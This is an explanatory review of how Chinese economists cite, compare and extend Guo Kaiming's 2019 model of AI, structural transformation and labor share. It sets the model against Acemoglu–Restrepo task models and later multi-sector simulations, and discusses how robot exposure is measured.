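# How Chinese economists have received Guo Kaiming's 2019 paper on AI and labor's share of income

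## What did Guo's 2019 paper argue about AI and the labor share?

The labor share is the fraction of income in an economy, industry or firm that goes to workers. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. A common worry is that artificial intelligence (AI) will shrink the labor share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) describes the concern that wages will fall as a result.

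In China, AI's effect on the labor share is hard to separate from that of structural transformation, the movement of output and employment between broad sectors. Chinese factories have adopted industrial robots in large numbers while the economy has been moving from manufacturing toward services. This movement affects the labor share because sectors differ in how much of their income they pay to workers. When a sector that pays workers a larger share grows at the expense of one that pays a smaller share, the national labor share rises, even if no firm changes how it produces.

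Guo Kaiming connected AI and the labor share in a 2019 theoretical paper. Guo is a professor of economics at Lingnan College, Sun Yat-sen University, in Guangzhou, and received a doctorate from Peking University in 2012. The staff page, Sun Yat-sen University's *GUO Kaiming*, gives the paper's English title as "Artificial Intelligence, Structural Transformation and Labor Share" and places it in issue 7 of *Management World*, a Chinese journal of economics and management. The Chinese title refers to "changes" (变动) in the labor share, which could mean a rise or a fall.

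### The argument as later economists cite it

Two later Chinese papers give short, secondhand accounts of what Guo argued, and they pick out different parts.

Pan, Gai and Hu (2026), in *人工智能、职业技能结构与产业结构转型* (AI, occupational skills and structural transformation), cite Guo in describing AI as a general-purpose technology with the spillovers of infrastructure, so that it can affect every industry. A spillover is a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it. For example, a new road helps every company along the route, including those that did not ask for it.

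That comparison changes what an economist has to model. A robot that replaces a welder affects the car industry, but a technology that reaches car plants, banks and hospitals at once changes costs in all of them, probably by different amounts, and so changes their relative prices. Pan and colleagues go on to say that AI raises productivity in manufacturing and that this pushes structural transformation further. For the second claim, they cite Ngai and Pissarides (2007) and Herrendorf and colleagues (2014), not Guo.

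The other account, by Li, Yan and Pan (2023) in *人工智能、劳动力任务类型与城市规模工资溢价* (AI, types of work and the wage premium of large cities), concerns the result. They cite Guo for the claim that AI lowers the labor share in the economy as a whole. The same clause also cites a 2018 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose models divide production into tasks that either labor or capital can do.

That clause is weak evidence of what the paper argued, because it gives neither the size of the fall nor the conditions under which it occurs, and theoretical models of this type often produce a fall under some conditions and a rise under others. The neutral wording of Guo's title fits a conditional result at least as well as a flat prediction of decline. Citations this brief also leave out Guo's production functions, assumptions, propositions and policy advice.

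### From a shared technology to a movement of workers

Multi-sector growth theory, the field in which Guo has published most, has a standard explanation of how a technology that every industry uses can change the labor share. The steps come from textbooks and are not Guo's propositions, and the numbers are illustrative.

Economists measure AI's effect on a sector's output by its output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when AI alone increases by 1 percent. Suppose AI is freely available to all firms, as a public road is, and has an output elasticity of 0.2 in manufacturing and 0.1 in services. A 10 percent increase in AI then lets manufacturers produce about 2 percent more with the same workers and machines, and service firms about 1 percent more. If the sectors are otherwise alike and firms compete on price, manufactured goods become about 1 percent cheaper relative to services.

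Buyers then react, and how strongly they react depends on the elasticity of substitution. This number expresses how readily one product or input replaces another when their relative price changes. Above 1 the two are good substitutes, and below 1 they are poor ones. A larger price change makes the arithmetic easier to see. Let manufactured goods become 10 percent cheaper relative to services, with each sector starting at half of all spending:

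- With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers increase their purchases of goods relative to services by only about 5 percent. That does not make up for the lower price, so services' share of spending rises from 50 percent to about 51.3 percent.
- With an elasticity of 1.5, relative purchases of goods rise by about 17 percent, and services' share of spending falls to about 48.7 percent.

Workers and capital follow the spending, which can produce a result that looks perverse. When goods and services are poor substitutes, a technology that helps manufacturing most will move workers out of manufacturing, because factories need fewer people to meet demand that has hardly grown.

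Guo later found the same pattern in a study of China's large tax reductions. Guo and Gong (2023), in *减税降费与产业结构变迁* (tax and fee cuts and structural change), found that under certain conditions the cuts raise manufacturing's share of real output (the quantity of things produced) while also raising services' share of employment and of nominal output (output at current prices). Both can happen because, as in the case above with an elasticity of 0.5, manufacturing produces relatively more goods, but their price falls so far that the sector earns a smaller share of total spending.

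The effects in Guo and Gong's tax paper appear when capital and labor are fairly good substitutes within a sector, or when the products of different sectors are fairly poor substitutes. Though it isn't evidence about AI, the paper shows that results in Guo's kind of model can depend heavily on these two elasticities of substitution, which economists have to estimate and often dispute.

### What happens inside a sector

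The elasticity between capital and labor affects the labor share more directly, because it changes how each sector divides its own income. Suppose a sector pays half its income to workers and half to the owners of capital, and capital becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labor. If the elasticity is 1.5, firms increase capital per worker by about 17 percent, and the labor share falls from 0.50 to about 0.487. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms increase capital per worker by only about 5 percent, and the labor share rises to about 0.513. Cheaper machines can therefore raise labor's share if firms cannot easily substitute them for workers.

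AI complicates this because it can replace conventional capital as well as workers. Software that schedules deliveries well may let a company run fewer trucks, and a system that predicts breakdowns may let a plant keep fewer spare machines. Suppose a sector with an income of 100, split evenly between labor and conventional capital, begins to pay 10 to AI suppliers while its total income stays the same. If all 10 comes out of wages, the labor share falls to 0.40. If it comes out of payments to conventional capital, the labor share stays at 0.50, and if half comes from each, the share falls to 0.45. A model in which AI can replace only labor excludes the last two cases.

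### Infrastructure in Guo's other work

Guo's comparison between AI and infrastructure relates to his other research. From 2019 to 2022, he held a Guangdong provincial grant to study how changes in infrastructure investment affect industrial upgrading and the distribution of income between labor and capital. That subject is close to the AI paper's, with infrastructure in place of AI.

Four months after the AI paper, Guo and Wang (2019) published *Effects of Infrastructure Investment on Structural Change and Productivity Growth*, which models infrastructure itself. Its general equilibrium model solves for prices, wages and the allocation of inputs in all sectors together. In the model, infrastructure investment affects structural transformation through three channels, which Guo and Wang call the price, investment and income effects. They applied the model to China from 1981 to 2017 and found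 that infrastructure investment had slowed the rise of services but sped up labor productivity growth. They advised China to keep investing for the sake of productivity, but to change the mix of projects if it also wanted to upgrade its industrial structure.

In that finding, an input that benefits the whole economy slowed the move to services, although the simple price explanation with poor substitutes might suggest the opposite. One likely reason is that building infrastructure takes steel, cement and machinery. Guo had been studying the role of investment for some time. He gave a talk on it at Jinan University, announced in the seminar notice *经济与社会研究院SEMINAR第57期* (2017). According to the abstract, investment spending is spread across sectors very differently from consumer spending, and services make up a growing part of it. Guo proposed technological change specific to investment as a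 fundamental force behind the rise of services.

So a technology that resembles infrastructure can move workers between sectors in at least two ways. It changes how productive each sector is, and it creates demand for whatever people need to build it. For AI, that demand would include chips and data centers as well as programmers, and it is not obvious whether the balance favors manufacturing or services.

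### Adding up the sectors

The last step is to combine the sectors' labor shares into a national labor share, which is their average weighted by each sector's share of output. The national share can change because labor shares change within sectors (the within-sector effect) or because the sectors' weights change (the between-sector effect).

Here is an invented example. Manufacturing and services each begin with half of output. Services then grow, and manufacturers automate.

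| | Share of output, before | Share of output, after | Labor share, before | Labor share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 50% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Services | 50% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Whole economy | 100% | 100% | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The total labor share is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.55 before the change and 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.54 after it. If services rose to 60 percent of output and both sectors kept their old labor shares, the total would be 0.56, so the between-sector effect is +0.01. The within-sector effect is -0.02, because manufacturing's labor share falls by 0.05 and manufacturing now makes up 40 percent of output. The net change is -0.01.

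The national labor share can therefore barely change even when two larger effects are pushing it in opposite directions. In this example, services would have to reach two-thirds of output, rather than 60 percent, for their growth to fully offset automation in the factories. If the two sectors had started with the same labor share, the shift of output toward services would have had no between-sector effect.

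The split also depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If manufacturing's labor share falls first, while the sector still makes up half of output, the within-sector effect is -0.025 and the between-sector effect is +0.015, but the total is still -0.01. Researchers have to choose a convention, and those who choose different ones can get different splits from the same data.

A lower labor share does not necessarily make workers poorer. If output in the example grew by 10 percent, from 100 to 110, labor's income would rise from 55 to 59.4 despite the lower share. Autor and Kausik prove more generally that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the actual labor share is above that level, further automation raises wages even as it lowers labor's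 share of output.

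## How does Guo's model compare with Acemoglu and Restrepo's task-based models?

Guo's paper starts from industries, while the models economists most often use to study automation start from tasks, the separate pieces of work that go into a product. A car plant, for example, can use a worker or a machine for welding, painting, inspection and scheduling. In a task-based model, automation means capital takes over a task that workers used to do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known versions, including *Modeling Automation* and *The Race between Man and Machine*, both from 2018.

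### Tasks and the threshold

Yi and Zhou (2026), in *人工智能时代的中国人力资本研究* (research on Chinese human capital in the age of AI), explain why economists wanted a new kind of model. In older models, capital and several types of labor enter production directly, and a new technology makes one or more of them more productive. Under common assumptions, and with fixed supplies of workers and machines, better machines then raise the pay of every type of worker. This is hard to reconcile with cases where demand for a skill falls outright. Yi and Zhou cite the least skilled white men in the United States, whose earnings fell in absolute terms after 1970.

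Li and Wang (2026), in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (how does AI progress affect inequality?), summarize a simplified version of the *Race* model. Tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, and workers' advantage over machines grows along the line. Capital does the tasks below a threshold, I\*, and labor does the rest. Apart from a constant, output is

Y = K^(1 − N + I\*) × L^(N − I\*)

where K is capital and L is labor. The exponent on labor is also the labor share, so the labor share equals N − I\*.

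Suppose N is 1 and I\* is 0.4, which gives a labor share of 0.6. Three things can then happen:

- If firms automate another tenth of the tasks, I\* rises to 0.5 and the labor share falls to 0.5. This is the displacement effect.
- If new tasks then appear at the top of the line, so that N rises to 1.1, the labor share returns to 0.6. The line always has a length of 1, so the new tasks push out the oldest ones, which machines were doing.
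- Automation also makes production cheaper and raises output. This productivity effect can raise wages, but in this version it leaves the labor share alone.

Yi and Zhou add another effect, which arises when machines get better at tasks they already do. The labor share falls if tasks are good substitutes for one another, because firms shift toward the machines' tasks, and rises if tasks are poor substitutes. In the formula above, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, exactly between these cases, so the effect disappears.

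### Where the two models differ

Hu, Wang and Gao (2026) summarize Guo's argument in one sentence of *构建中国人工智能经济学自主知识体系的思考与建议* (on building an independent Chinese body of knowledge in AI economics). They say Guo holds that a study of AI and the labor share has to consider how industries differ in AI's output elasticity and in their elasticities of substitution. This summary and the infrastructure comparison that Pan and colleagues cite are enough to compare Guo's model with the task model, though only secondhand.

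The two models define AI differently. In Guo's model, it resembles infrastructure, an input that every industry shares. In the task model, AI is any technology that moves the threshold between tasks done by capital and tasks done by labor, so an algorithm that reads X-rays is treated the same way as a robot that welds. Automation in this sense takes work from labor by definition, but a shared input need not, since it can also reduce the need for trucks or spare machines. Acemoglu reduced this difference in a 2024 paper in which, as Li and Wang describe it, AI can also help workers with tasks they keep and improve tasks that capital already does.

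The labor share also changes for different reasons in the two models. In Guo's argument, differences between industries matter because they determine which industries grow. The simplified task model has one final product, so there is no between-sector effect, and the share depends only on whether automation outpaces the creation of new tasks. None of the three short accounts of Guo's paper mentions new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo consider the main long-run support for labor demand.

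The single product is a simplification that the task-based approach does not require. Yi and Zhou describe a 2022 study in which Acemoglu and Restrepo linked the wages of different groups of American workers to changes in the tasks of different industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in US wages over four decades to automation.

### A task model with two Chinese sectors

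Lu, Cui and Wang's *Automation Technology, Structural Change, and the Evolution of Income Distribution in China* (2023) combines tasks with structural transformation by extending *Modeling Automation* to two sectors, manufacturing and services. "Manufacturing" here means China's whole secondary sector, including mining, construction and utilities. Each sector has its own workforce, but they share one stock of capital. The range of tasks is fixed, so the model has no new-task effect.

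Their central result is that a sector's capital share equals the share of its tasks that capital does. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Each sector combines its tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 1. A task that becomes 10 percent cheaper then sells about 11 percent more, and spending on it stays the same. Since the tasks also have equal weight, each one receives an equal slice of the sector's income.
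2. Either capital or labor does the whole of a task, and competition leaves no profit. All the spending on a task therefore goes to whichever input does it.
3. If capital does a fraction α of the tasks, it receives a fraction α of the income, and labor receives 1 − α.

With 100 tasks and an income of 100, a sector that has automated 40 tasks pays 40 to capital and 60 to workers.

Li and Wang describe a 2024 model by Jones and Liu in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that are automated divided by an index of how productive the machines are. If 40 percent of tasks are automated and the index is 1.25, capital receives 32 percent of income. Better machines lower the price of the tasks they do, so a larger share of spending goes to the tasks that people still do.

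Writing φ for a sector's share of output, with m for manufacturing and s for services, Lu, Cui and Wang obtain

labor share = 1 − φₘαₘ − φₛαₛ

and split any small change in it into two parts:

change = (αₘ − αₛ) × dφₛ − (φₘ × dαₘ + φₛ × dαₛ)

The first part is the between-sector effect. It is positive when services grow, provided they are less automated than manufacturing. The second is the within-sector effect, which Lu, Cui and Wang call automation. The table gives their historical results and three of their simulations up to 2050.

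| Period or scenario | Labor share (%) | Structure (points) | Automation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | 77.5 to 59.6 | +1.1 | −19.0 |
| 2012–2020 | 59.6 to 66.0 | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| 2020–2050, capital grows 5% a year | 66.0 to 41.2 | −11.2 | −13.6 |
| 2020–2050, service workforce grows 2% a year | 66.0 to about 72.6 | +5.0 | +1.6 |
| 2020–2050, manufacturing workforce shrinks 2% a year | 66.0 to 63.8 | +1.5 | −3.7 |

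Each simulation changes one input and holds the others fixed, so none is a forecast. Lu, Cui and Wang conclude that the labor share fell mainly because of automation and recovered mainly because of structural transformation.

The historical labor shares also come from the model. Lu, Cui and Wang calculated them by feeding it official data on output, wages and employment, along with an assumed 15 percent return on capital. They note that their result is close to an adjusted estimate by two other Chinese economists, which falls from 74.9 percent in 1998 to 62 percent in 2007 and recovers to 69.4 percent in 2020. Yi and Zhou, who use the *China Statistical Yearbook*, report much lower shares and a shallower dip, from about 54 percent in 1992 to 48–49 percent between 2006 and 2011, then back up to 53 percent in 2023. The U shape therefore looks fairly reliable, but the size of the fall, and so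 the 19 points attributed to automation, depends a good deal on how economists measure labor income.

Lu, Cui and Wang also had to choose the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors. They set it at 3 and used 2 as a check. Capital growth makes manufactured goods cheaper because manufacturing uses more capital, and with an elasticity this high, output moves back toward manufacturing in the first simulation. With an elasticity below 1, output moves away from manufacturing. They tried such values but rejected them because the model then fitted the recovery in the labor share poorly. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a model, but it means the recovery can't also serve as independent evidence for the high elasticity.

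I would be most careful with the word "automation".

The automation component here covers every kind of capital, including offices, apartments and construction equipment. Between 2012 and 2020 it raised the labor share, while China's stock of industrial robots kept growing, to about 943,000 in 2020. In the model, the labor share kept falling in manufacturing during those years but recovered in services. Lu, Cui and Wang suggest separating buildings from equipment in future work. Until someone does, the 19 points are better read as a rise in capital's share within sectors than as the effect of robots or AI.

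### Automation as a choice

Lu, Cui and Wang's main argument for their model is that firms decide how much to automate. Cheaper capital or a higher minimum wage gives them a reason to replace workers, so an economist who treats automation as an outside event misses part of the cause. In their model, a firm compares the wage, w, with the cost of capital, R, and automates up to the task where the two inputs cost the same:

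w/R = λα^η

Here λ is the skill of the sector's workers, and η measures how quickly workers' advantage grows as tasks become more complex. Lu, Cui and Wang put η at about 1.22 on average. If a sector has automated 40 percent of its tasks and wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, the automated share will rise to about 43 percent, and the sector's labor share will fall from 0.60 to about 0.57.

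In the task-based model, firms hand over more tasks to machines whenever capital becomes relatively cheaper, so capital and labor always behave as good substitutes within a sector. In the example, the implied elasticity of substitution is about 2.4. Cheaper machines therefore cannot raise labor's share in this model. Guo's model takes the elasticity as given, so it can allow for labor's share to rise or fall.

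The argument partly answers a limit in Guo's paper if Guo treats the elasticities as fixed features of each industry, as Hu, Wang and Gao's sentence suggests. Lu, Cui and Wang let the division of income within a sector respond to prices, but their model has no separate AI input. The supply of capital and of the two kinds of workers, along with workers' skills, drives their results, and they take the number of workers in each sector as given. Their model would need another source of change to address Guo's question of what happens to industries when AI advances.

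They don't direct the argument at Guo either. They cite the 2019 paper once, in a list of Chinese work on structural transformation that also includes two later papers by Guo and coauthors. They complain that few studies of China's labor share or of the wage gap between sectors consider automation that firms choose. They also list the *Race* paper among studies in which automation comes from outside the model. This is only partly right, because in the paper's full model Acemoglu and Restrepo let the direction of research respond to the relative cost of capital and labor.

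Yi and Zhou go further with this objection, arguing that firms in the standard task framework adopt every useful technology automatically and at no cost. In their example, two identical firms decide whether to let AI take over a task such as writing reports, then compete for customers and workers. Under some conditions, only one firm adopts AI. It stops hiring report writers and its rival hires more of them, while total demand for report writers and their wage both fall. A study of individual firms could then find employment growing at some of them even as the occupation shrinks.

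Lu, Cui and Wang's model cannot produce this split because it has only one representative firm per sector. It also leaves out the institutions that Li and Wang emphasize, such as wage rules, unions and internal promotion, which may lead a firm to use AI to assist its staff instead of replacing them. Ownership probably matters in China as well. Yi and Zhou expect state-owned firms to replace workers more gradually than private ones, since the state also wants them to keep employment stable.

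### What recent Chinese surveys treat as standard

Chinese surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly start from the task framework. In *人工智能时代劳动力市场理论与结构计量研究* (labor market theory and structural econometrics in the age of AI), Yi, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report on a forum that the National Natural Science Foundation of China organized. They write that theoretical research on AI and firms' demand for labor relies mainly on the task framework, and they want to extend it to cover workers' choices and cooperation with AI. They cite 61 references, none by Guo.

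Yi and Zhou call the task-based framework the benchmark. They cite Guo in one footnote, next to a paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, as an example of early results on AI and the labor share. They mistakenly list the journal for Guo's paper as *Economic Research Journal* instead of *Management World*.

Li and Wang organize their account of wages and jobs around the task model and do not cite Guo. The omission is odd because they raise the subject of Guo's paper, shifts in demand between sectors. They write that models of AI and the labor share seldom consider these shifts, even though growth in labor-intensive services could offset automation in manufacturing. For this they cite a 2021 paper by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri on long-run structural change.

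Of the four groups, only Hu, Wang and Gao describe Guo's argument in the text. They treat the *Race* model as a classic and credit it with encouraging researchers to break national data down by industry and firm, but offer no evidence for that influence.

These four surveys are not independent of one another, since Yi and Zhou worked on two of them, and Li and Wang belong to the same school at Peking University. Three of the four also deal mainly with jobs, skills and wages, which are natural to analyze in terms of tasks. A survey of structural transformation might well discuss Guo's model at greater length.

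Hu, Wang and Gao are also the least satisfied with the standard approach. They object that economists equate AI with automation and then measure it by counting industrial robots, which are an older technology. They think AI can change how whole industries organize production. This view is closer to Guo's comparison of AI with infrastructure than to Acemoglu and Restrepo's threshold between tasks done by workers and tasks done by machines, though Hu, Wang and Gao do not make that connection.

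## How have later Chinese papers used and extended Guo's argument?

Some papers cite Guo's 2019 paper without using its model. Pan, Gai and Hu cite it for the comparison between AI and infrastructure and for the idea that AI changes the industrial structure because its effects differ between industries, but their model comes from a 2022 paper on occupations by Duernecker and Herrendorf. Hao and Li (2021), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Reduce Regional Inequality?*, cite a 2019 work by Guo, most likely this one, for the observation that some industries use AI more than others. They study innovation and purchasing power in Chinese provinces, which has little to do with the labor share.

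In *企业数字化转型、岗位结构变迁与要素收入分配* (digital transformation of firms, job structure and the distribution of income), Song, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) name Guo's paper among those that use multi-sector models to study how new information technology affects structural transformation and the labor share. They think such models offer a usable framework but lack econometric tests. But the equations they adopt come from a 2024 paper by Guo and Pan Shan.

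| Paper | What it cites Guo (2019) for | Source of its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Pan, Gai and Hu | AI as infrastructure; AI's effect on industrial structure | Duernecker and Herrendorf |
| Song and colleagues | Multi-sector models of technology and the labor share | Pan and Guo |
| Lu, Cui and Wang | One item in a list on structural transformation | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
| Hao and Li | Differences in AI use between industries | None (provincial regressions) |

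### Guo's later work with coauthors

Guo co-wrote the closest extensions. In *人工智能、岗位结构变迁与服务型制造* (AI, job structure and service-oriented manufacturing), Pan and Guo (2024) look at jobs within manufacturing, which include both production jobs and service jobs such as design and sales. In their model, AI favors production jobs. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of job is below 1, manufacturing employment then shifts toward service jobs. Manufacturing also becomes more productive relative to services, and its share of real output holds steady.

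Pan and Guo also consider what happens if AI begins to help service jobs more. Productivity in services would catch up somewhat, which would ease Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of services to become more expensive because their productivity grows slowly while their wages must keep up with wages elsewhere.

Wang, Guo and Gong (2024) bring in skills and housework in *结构性就业矛盾、劳动时间配置与人工智能技术革命* (structural unemployment, the allocation of working time and the AI revolution). Structural unemployment here means a mismatch between the skills that workers have and the skills that employers want. AI can ease the mismatch in two ways:

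- In industries that use little skilled labor, smart machines replace workers. If the products of different industries are poor substitutes, workers move to skill-intensive industries, and demand for skilled workers rises relative to demand for unskilled ones.
- At home, smart appliances replace housework. The model assumes that less skilled people have a comparative advantage in housework, so the time this frees mainly increases the supply of less skilled labor.

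In a 2022 article in *China Industrial Economics*, Guo and Wang Yubing had already connected AI with how people divide their time. The 2024 paper with Gong depends on the same kinds of elasticities as Guo's original argument, low between industries and high between machines and workers. But it is mainly about how well workers match jobs, and Pan and Guo's paper is not mainly about the labor share either.

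### Three skills instead of one kind of worker

Pan, Gai and Hu distinguish kinds of work in more detail, dividing labor into routine skills (repetitive, standardized work), cognitive skills (analysis and problem solving) and social skills (communication, coordination and management). They measured these skills by matching words in China's official descriptions of occupations to categories in a thesaurus. By this measure, teaching is 84 percent cognitive and 1 percent routine, and restaurant service is 62 percent routine and 26 percent social. In 2010, routine skills made up 79 percent of employment in manufacturing and 40 percent in services.

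AI then makes each skill more productive, but by different amounts:

productivity of a skill = B × M^γ

M is the level of AI, γ is how strongly AI affects that skill, and B stands for older kinds of technology. Pan, Gai and Hu set γ at 0.8 for routine skills, 0.4 for cognitive skills and 0.2 for social skills. A 10 percent increase in AI therefore raises the productivity of routine skills by about 8 percent, cognitive skills by about 4 percent and social skills by about 2 percent.

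Within each sector, the elasticity of substitution between skills is about 0.8. If AI lets a hospital's record clerks work twice as fast, the hospital will want fewer clerks for each nurse, since extra records are a poor substitute for nursing. Something similar happens between sectors. Manufacturing relies more on routine skills than services do, so AI raises its productivity faster and makes its products relatively cheaper. Because the elasticity between manufacturing and services is 0.6, people don't buy enough extra goods to keep all the manufacturing workers employed.

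The table gives the change in each skill's share of employment over 30 simulated years, starting from 2010.

| Skill | Whole economy (points) | Within manufacturing (points) | Within services (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | −23.4 | −15.5 | −18.3 |
| Cognitive | +4.9 | +5.2 | +1.6 |
| Social | +18.5 | +10.3 | +16.7 |

Manufacturing's share of employment falls by 15.4 percentage points as people move to services, where less of the work is routine. Routine skills therefore decline more in the whole economy than in either sector. In Pan, Gai and Hu's breakdown, this shift accounts for about a quarter of the fall in routine skills and nearly half of the rise in cognitive skills.

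The directions of Pan, Gai and Hu's results are more credible than their sizes. They assume that AI grows by 30 percent a year, based on the growth of Chinese AI patent applications from 2010 to 2019. Compounded over the simulation, this makes routine work about 440 times as productive, cognitive work about 21 times and social work almost 5 times. It is hard to believe that patent counts translate into productivity at anything like this rate. By their own measure, the share of routine skills in China fell by only 6.3 percentage points between 1990 and 2020.

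AI is also the only thing that changes in the model, so the model attributes the whole movement out of manufacturing to AI. In reality, China accumulated capital after 2010, its population aged, and households spent more on services as they grew richer.

The results also depend on how the three skills are ranked by how much AI helps them. Pan, Gai and Hu base their ranking on research into the early stages of AI, but they also test what happens as AI gets better at cognitive work. In their strongest version, the cognitive share ends 1.8 points lower instead of 4.9 points higher, and manufacturing's share of employment falls by 11.4 points instead of 15.4. Even then, AI helps routine work most, which is a doubtful assumption for language models that translate and draft documents. If AI helped cognitive work most and the other two skills equally, services would gain more productivity than manufacturing,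 and under the same equations jobs would start to move toward manufacturing.

### What the split by skill adds

Guo's 2019 model may treat all workers as alike, though the evidence for this is thin. Song and colleagues discuss it separately from multi-sector models in which workers have different skills, and their examples of such models are two later papers by Guo and coauthors.

If it does, the split by skill helps explain why AI's output elasticity differs between industries. Pan, Gai and Hu suggest that it differs because industries employ different mixes of skills. The split also shows changes among workers that the labor share does not measure. If workers receive 55 percent of national income before and after AI arrives, those in routine jobs may still have lost work while those in jobs that use social skills gained it.

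But Pan, Gai and Hu's model has no capital, so workers receive all the income and the labor share is always 100 percent. Pan, Gai and Hu argue that adding capital would not change their main conclusions, because AI in the model works by making people more productive. That is a fair defense for a paper about skills and industries, but without capital the paper can extend only the part of Guo's argument about structural transformation, not the part about labor's share of income.

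### Digital technology and the labor share

Song and colleagues keep capital in the model, so they can track how labor's share of income changes. They study the digital transformation of companies, a broader subject than AI. In their model, one sector makes goods with capital and production workers, and the other provides services with capital and service workers. Digital technology makes capital more productive in both sectors.

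Three elasticities determine the results: 0.5 between goods and services, 1.5 between capital and labor in goods, and 1.2 between capital and labor in services. Song and colleagues prove that digital technology lowers the labor share within a sector when the elasticity between capital and labor is above 1, so the share has to fall in both sectors.

They simulate 50 periods in which digital technology improves by either 1 or 3 percent per period. They also compare an economy where workers cannot change jobs with one where they can do so freely.

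| | Labor share, 1% growth (points) | Labor share, 3% growth (points) | Production workers' share of jobs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers cannot move | −11.1 | −16.9 | No change |
| Workers move freely | −12.6 | −18.0 | −19.4 or −28.2 |

The pay of service and production workers diverges when workers cannot switch between the two kinds of job. If workers can switch freely, they move to the better-paid jobs until the gap closes. Song and colleagues argue that retraining and job searches are costly, so in practice workers do move but part of the gap remains.

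The within-sector and between-sector effects also have opposite signs in their result, as in Guo's argument. A rough calculation from their equations splits the fall of 11.1 points into a within-sector effect of about −14 points and a between-sector effect of about +3 points. The between-sector effect is positive because spending moves toward services.

Digital technology causes only some of that fall. Households in the model save 30 percent of their income, so capital keeps growing even if technology doesn't change. When digital technology is held at its starting level, the labor share in the model still falls by about 8 points. Song and colleagues do not report this baseline, and without it their simulation makes digital transformation look more harmful to labor than it is in their model.

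Their checks are also narrower than they seem. They raised the elasticity between capital and production workers from 1.5 to 2 and lowered the one between goods and services from 0.5 to 0.1, but they never tried a value below 1 for capital and labor, which could reverse the fall. They did also test the predictions with data on listed Chinese companies from 2007 to 2021.

It is reasonable to call Song and colleagues' paper an extension of Guo's line of work, since it cites the 2019 paper and adapts a model that Guo coauthored. It doesn't test the 2019 model, which treats AI as a shared input rather than an improvement in capital.

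### Is the elasticity between sectors above or below 1?

Pan, Gai and Hu set the elasticity between manufacturing and services at 0.6, while Lu, Cui and Wang set it at 3. Both papers count China's whole secondary sector as manufacturing, so different definitions of the sectors do not explain the gap.

In Pan, Gai and Hu's simulation, manufacturing becomes about 5.3 times as productive relative to services, and the relative price of manufactured goods falls by about 81 percent. With an elasticity of 0.6, people buy about 2.7 times as many goods relative to services. This increase is too small to make up for the lower price, so spending on goods relative to services roughly halves. The next table shows results from the same equations with other elasticities, keeping manufacturing's starting share of employment at 45 percent.

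| Elasticity between sectors | Manufacturing's share of employment after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0.6, as in Pan, Gai and Hu | 30% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2, as in Lu, Cui and Wang's check | 81% |
| 3, as in Lu, Cui and Wang's main model | 96% |

The last two figures are absurd as forecasts, mainly because AI grows so fast in this simulation. A smaller improvement in AI would move employment less, but in the same directions.

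The choice of elasticity also determines whether the between-sector effect raises or lowers the labor share. When a technology makes manufactured goods cheaper and the elasticity is below 1, the effect partly offsets the fall in the labor share that automation causes within sectors. If the elasticity is above 1, the effect adds to that fall.

Neither paper has strong evidence for its number. Pan, Gai and Hu chose 0.6 so that their model would match manufacturing's falling share of nonfarm employment from 2010 to 2023. AI is the only cause of change in the model, so the number also reflects anything else that moved workers into services. Lu, Cui and Wang ruled out values below 1 because of the poor fit already described. Song and colleagues take their 0.5 from a 2013 paper by Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, and Wang, Guo and Gong also assume a low value. Values below 1 are therefore more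 common in the papers close to Guo, but these papers share authors and models, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Prices offer a better way to choose between the two models, because both can produce growth in services but with opposite changes in relative prices. In Pan, Gai and Hu's model, services take a growing share of spending because they become relatively expensive and people keep buying them. In Lu, Cui and Wang's model, services can gain a larger share only if they become relatively cheap, for example because the service workforce grows. If spending on services rises by 10 percent relative to spending on manufactured goods, an elasticity of 0.6 implies that services have become about 27 percent more expensive relative to goods, while an elasticity of 3 implies that they have become about 5 percent cheaper. Neither paper used sector prices to set its elasticity.

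## Do Chinese data on robots and AI support Guo's mechanisms?

Testing Guo's argument requires knowing how much AI raises output in each sector, how workers, capital and spending then move between sectors, and how large the elasticities of substitution are. Chinese researchers have fairly good data on where people work. Their measures of AI are rougher, and they usually assume the elasticities or leave them out. The main Chinese studies of robots, AI and labor do not set out to test Guo's model, so at best they show whether parts of the argument are plausible.

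### Measuring robots and AI

Much of this research relies on the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body that publishes the number of industrial robots by country, industry and year. The counts do not show which Chinese city or company has the robots, so researchers estimate robot exposure, usually from the industries a city had before robots spread.

Guo Han and Feng (2026), in *人工智能时代的工资与劳动* (wages and work in the age of AI), use a version of this method. (Guo Han and Guo Kaiming are different economists.) They give each worker the following score:

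exposure = industry's share of the city's jobs in 2015 × (robots in the industry nationwide ÷ workers in the industry in 2014)

If Chinese manufacturing has 5 robots per 1,000 workers, a factory worker's exposure is 0.4 × 5 = 2 in a city where 40 percent of jobs are in manufacturing, and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in a city where 10 percent are. If the national number of robots doubles, the scores rise to 4 and 1, even though nobody has counted the robots in either city. The scores use employment from 2014 and 2015, so later layoffs don't change them. Guo Han and Feng also repeat their estimates with American robot counts, because Chinese wages affect how many robots Chinese firms buy but should have little effect on how many American firms buy.

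The method works tolerably for factories, but a count of industrial robots leaves out a bank that replaces clerks with software or a hospital that uses AI to read scans. This is a serious problem for testing Guo's argument, which depends on how AI's effects differ between industries. Because robot data show almost no AI in services, using them nearly assumes that AI helps manufacturing most.

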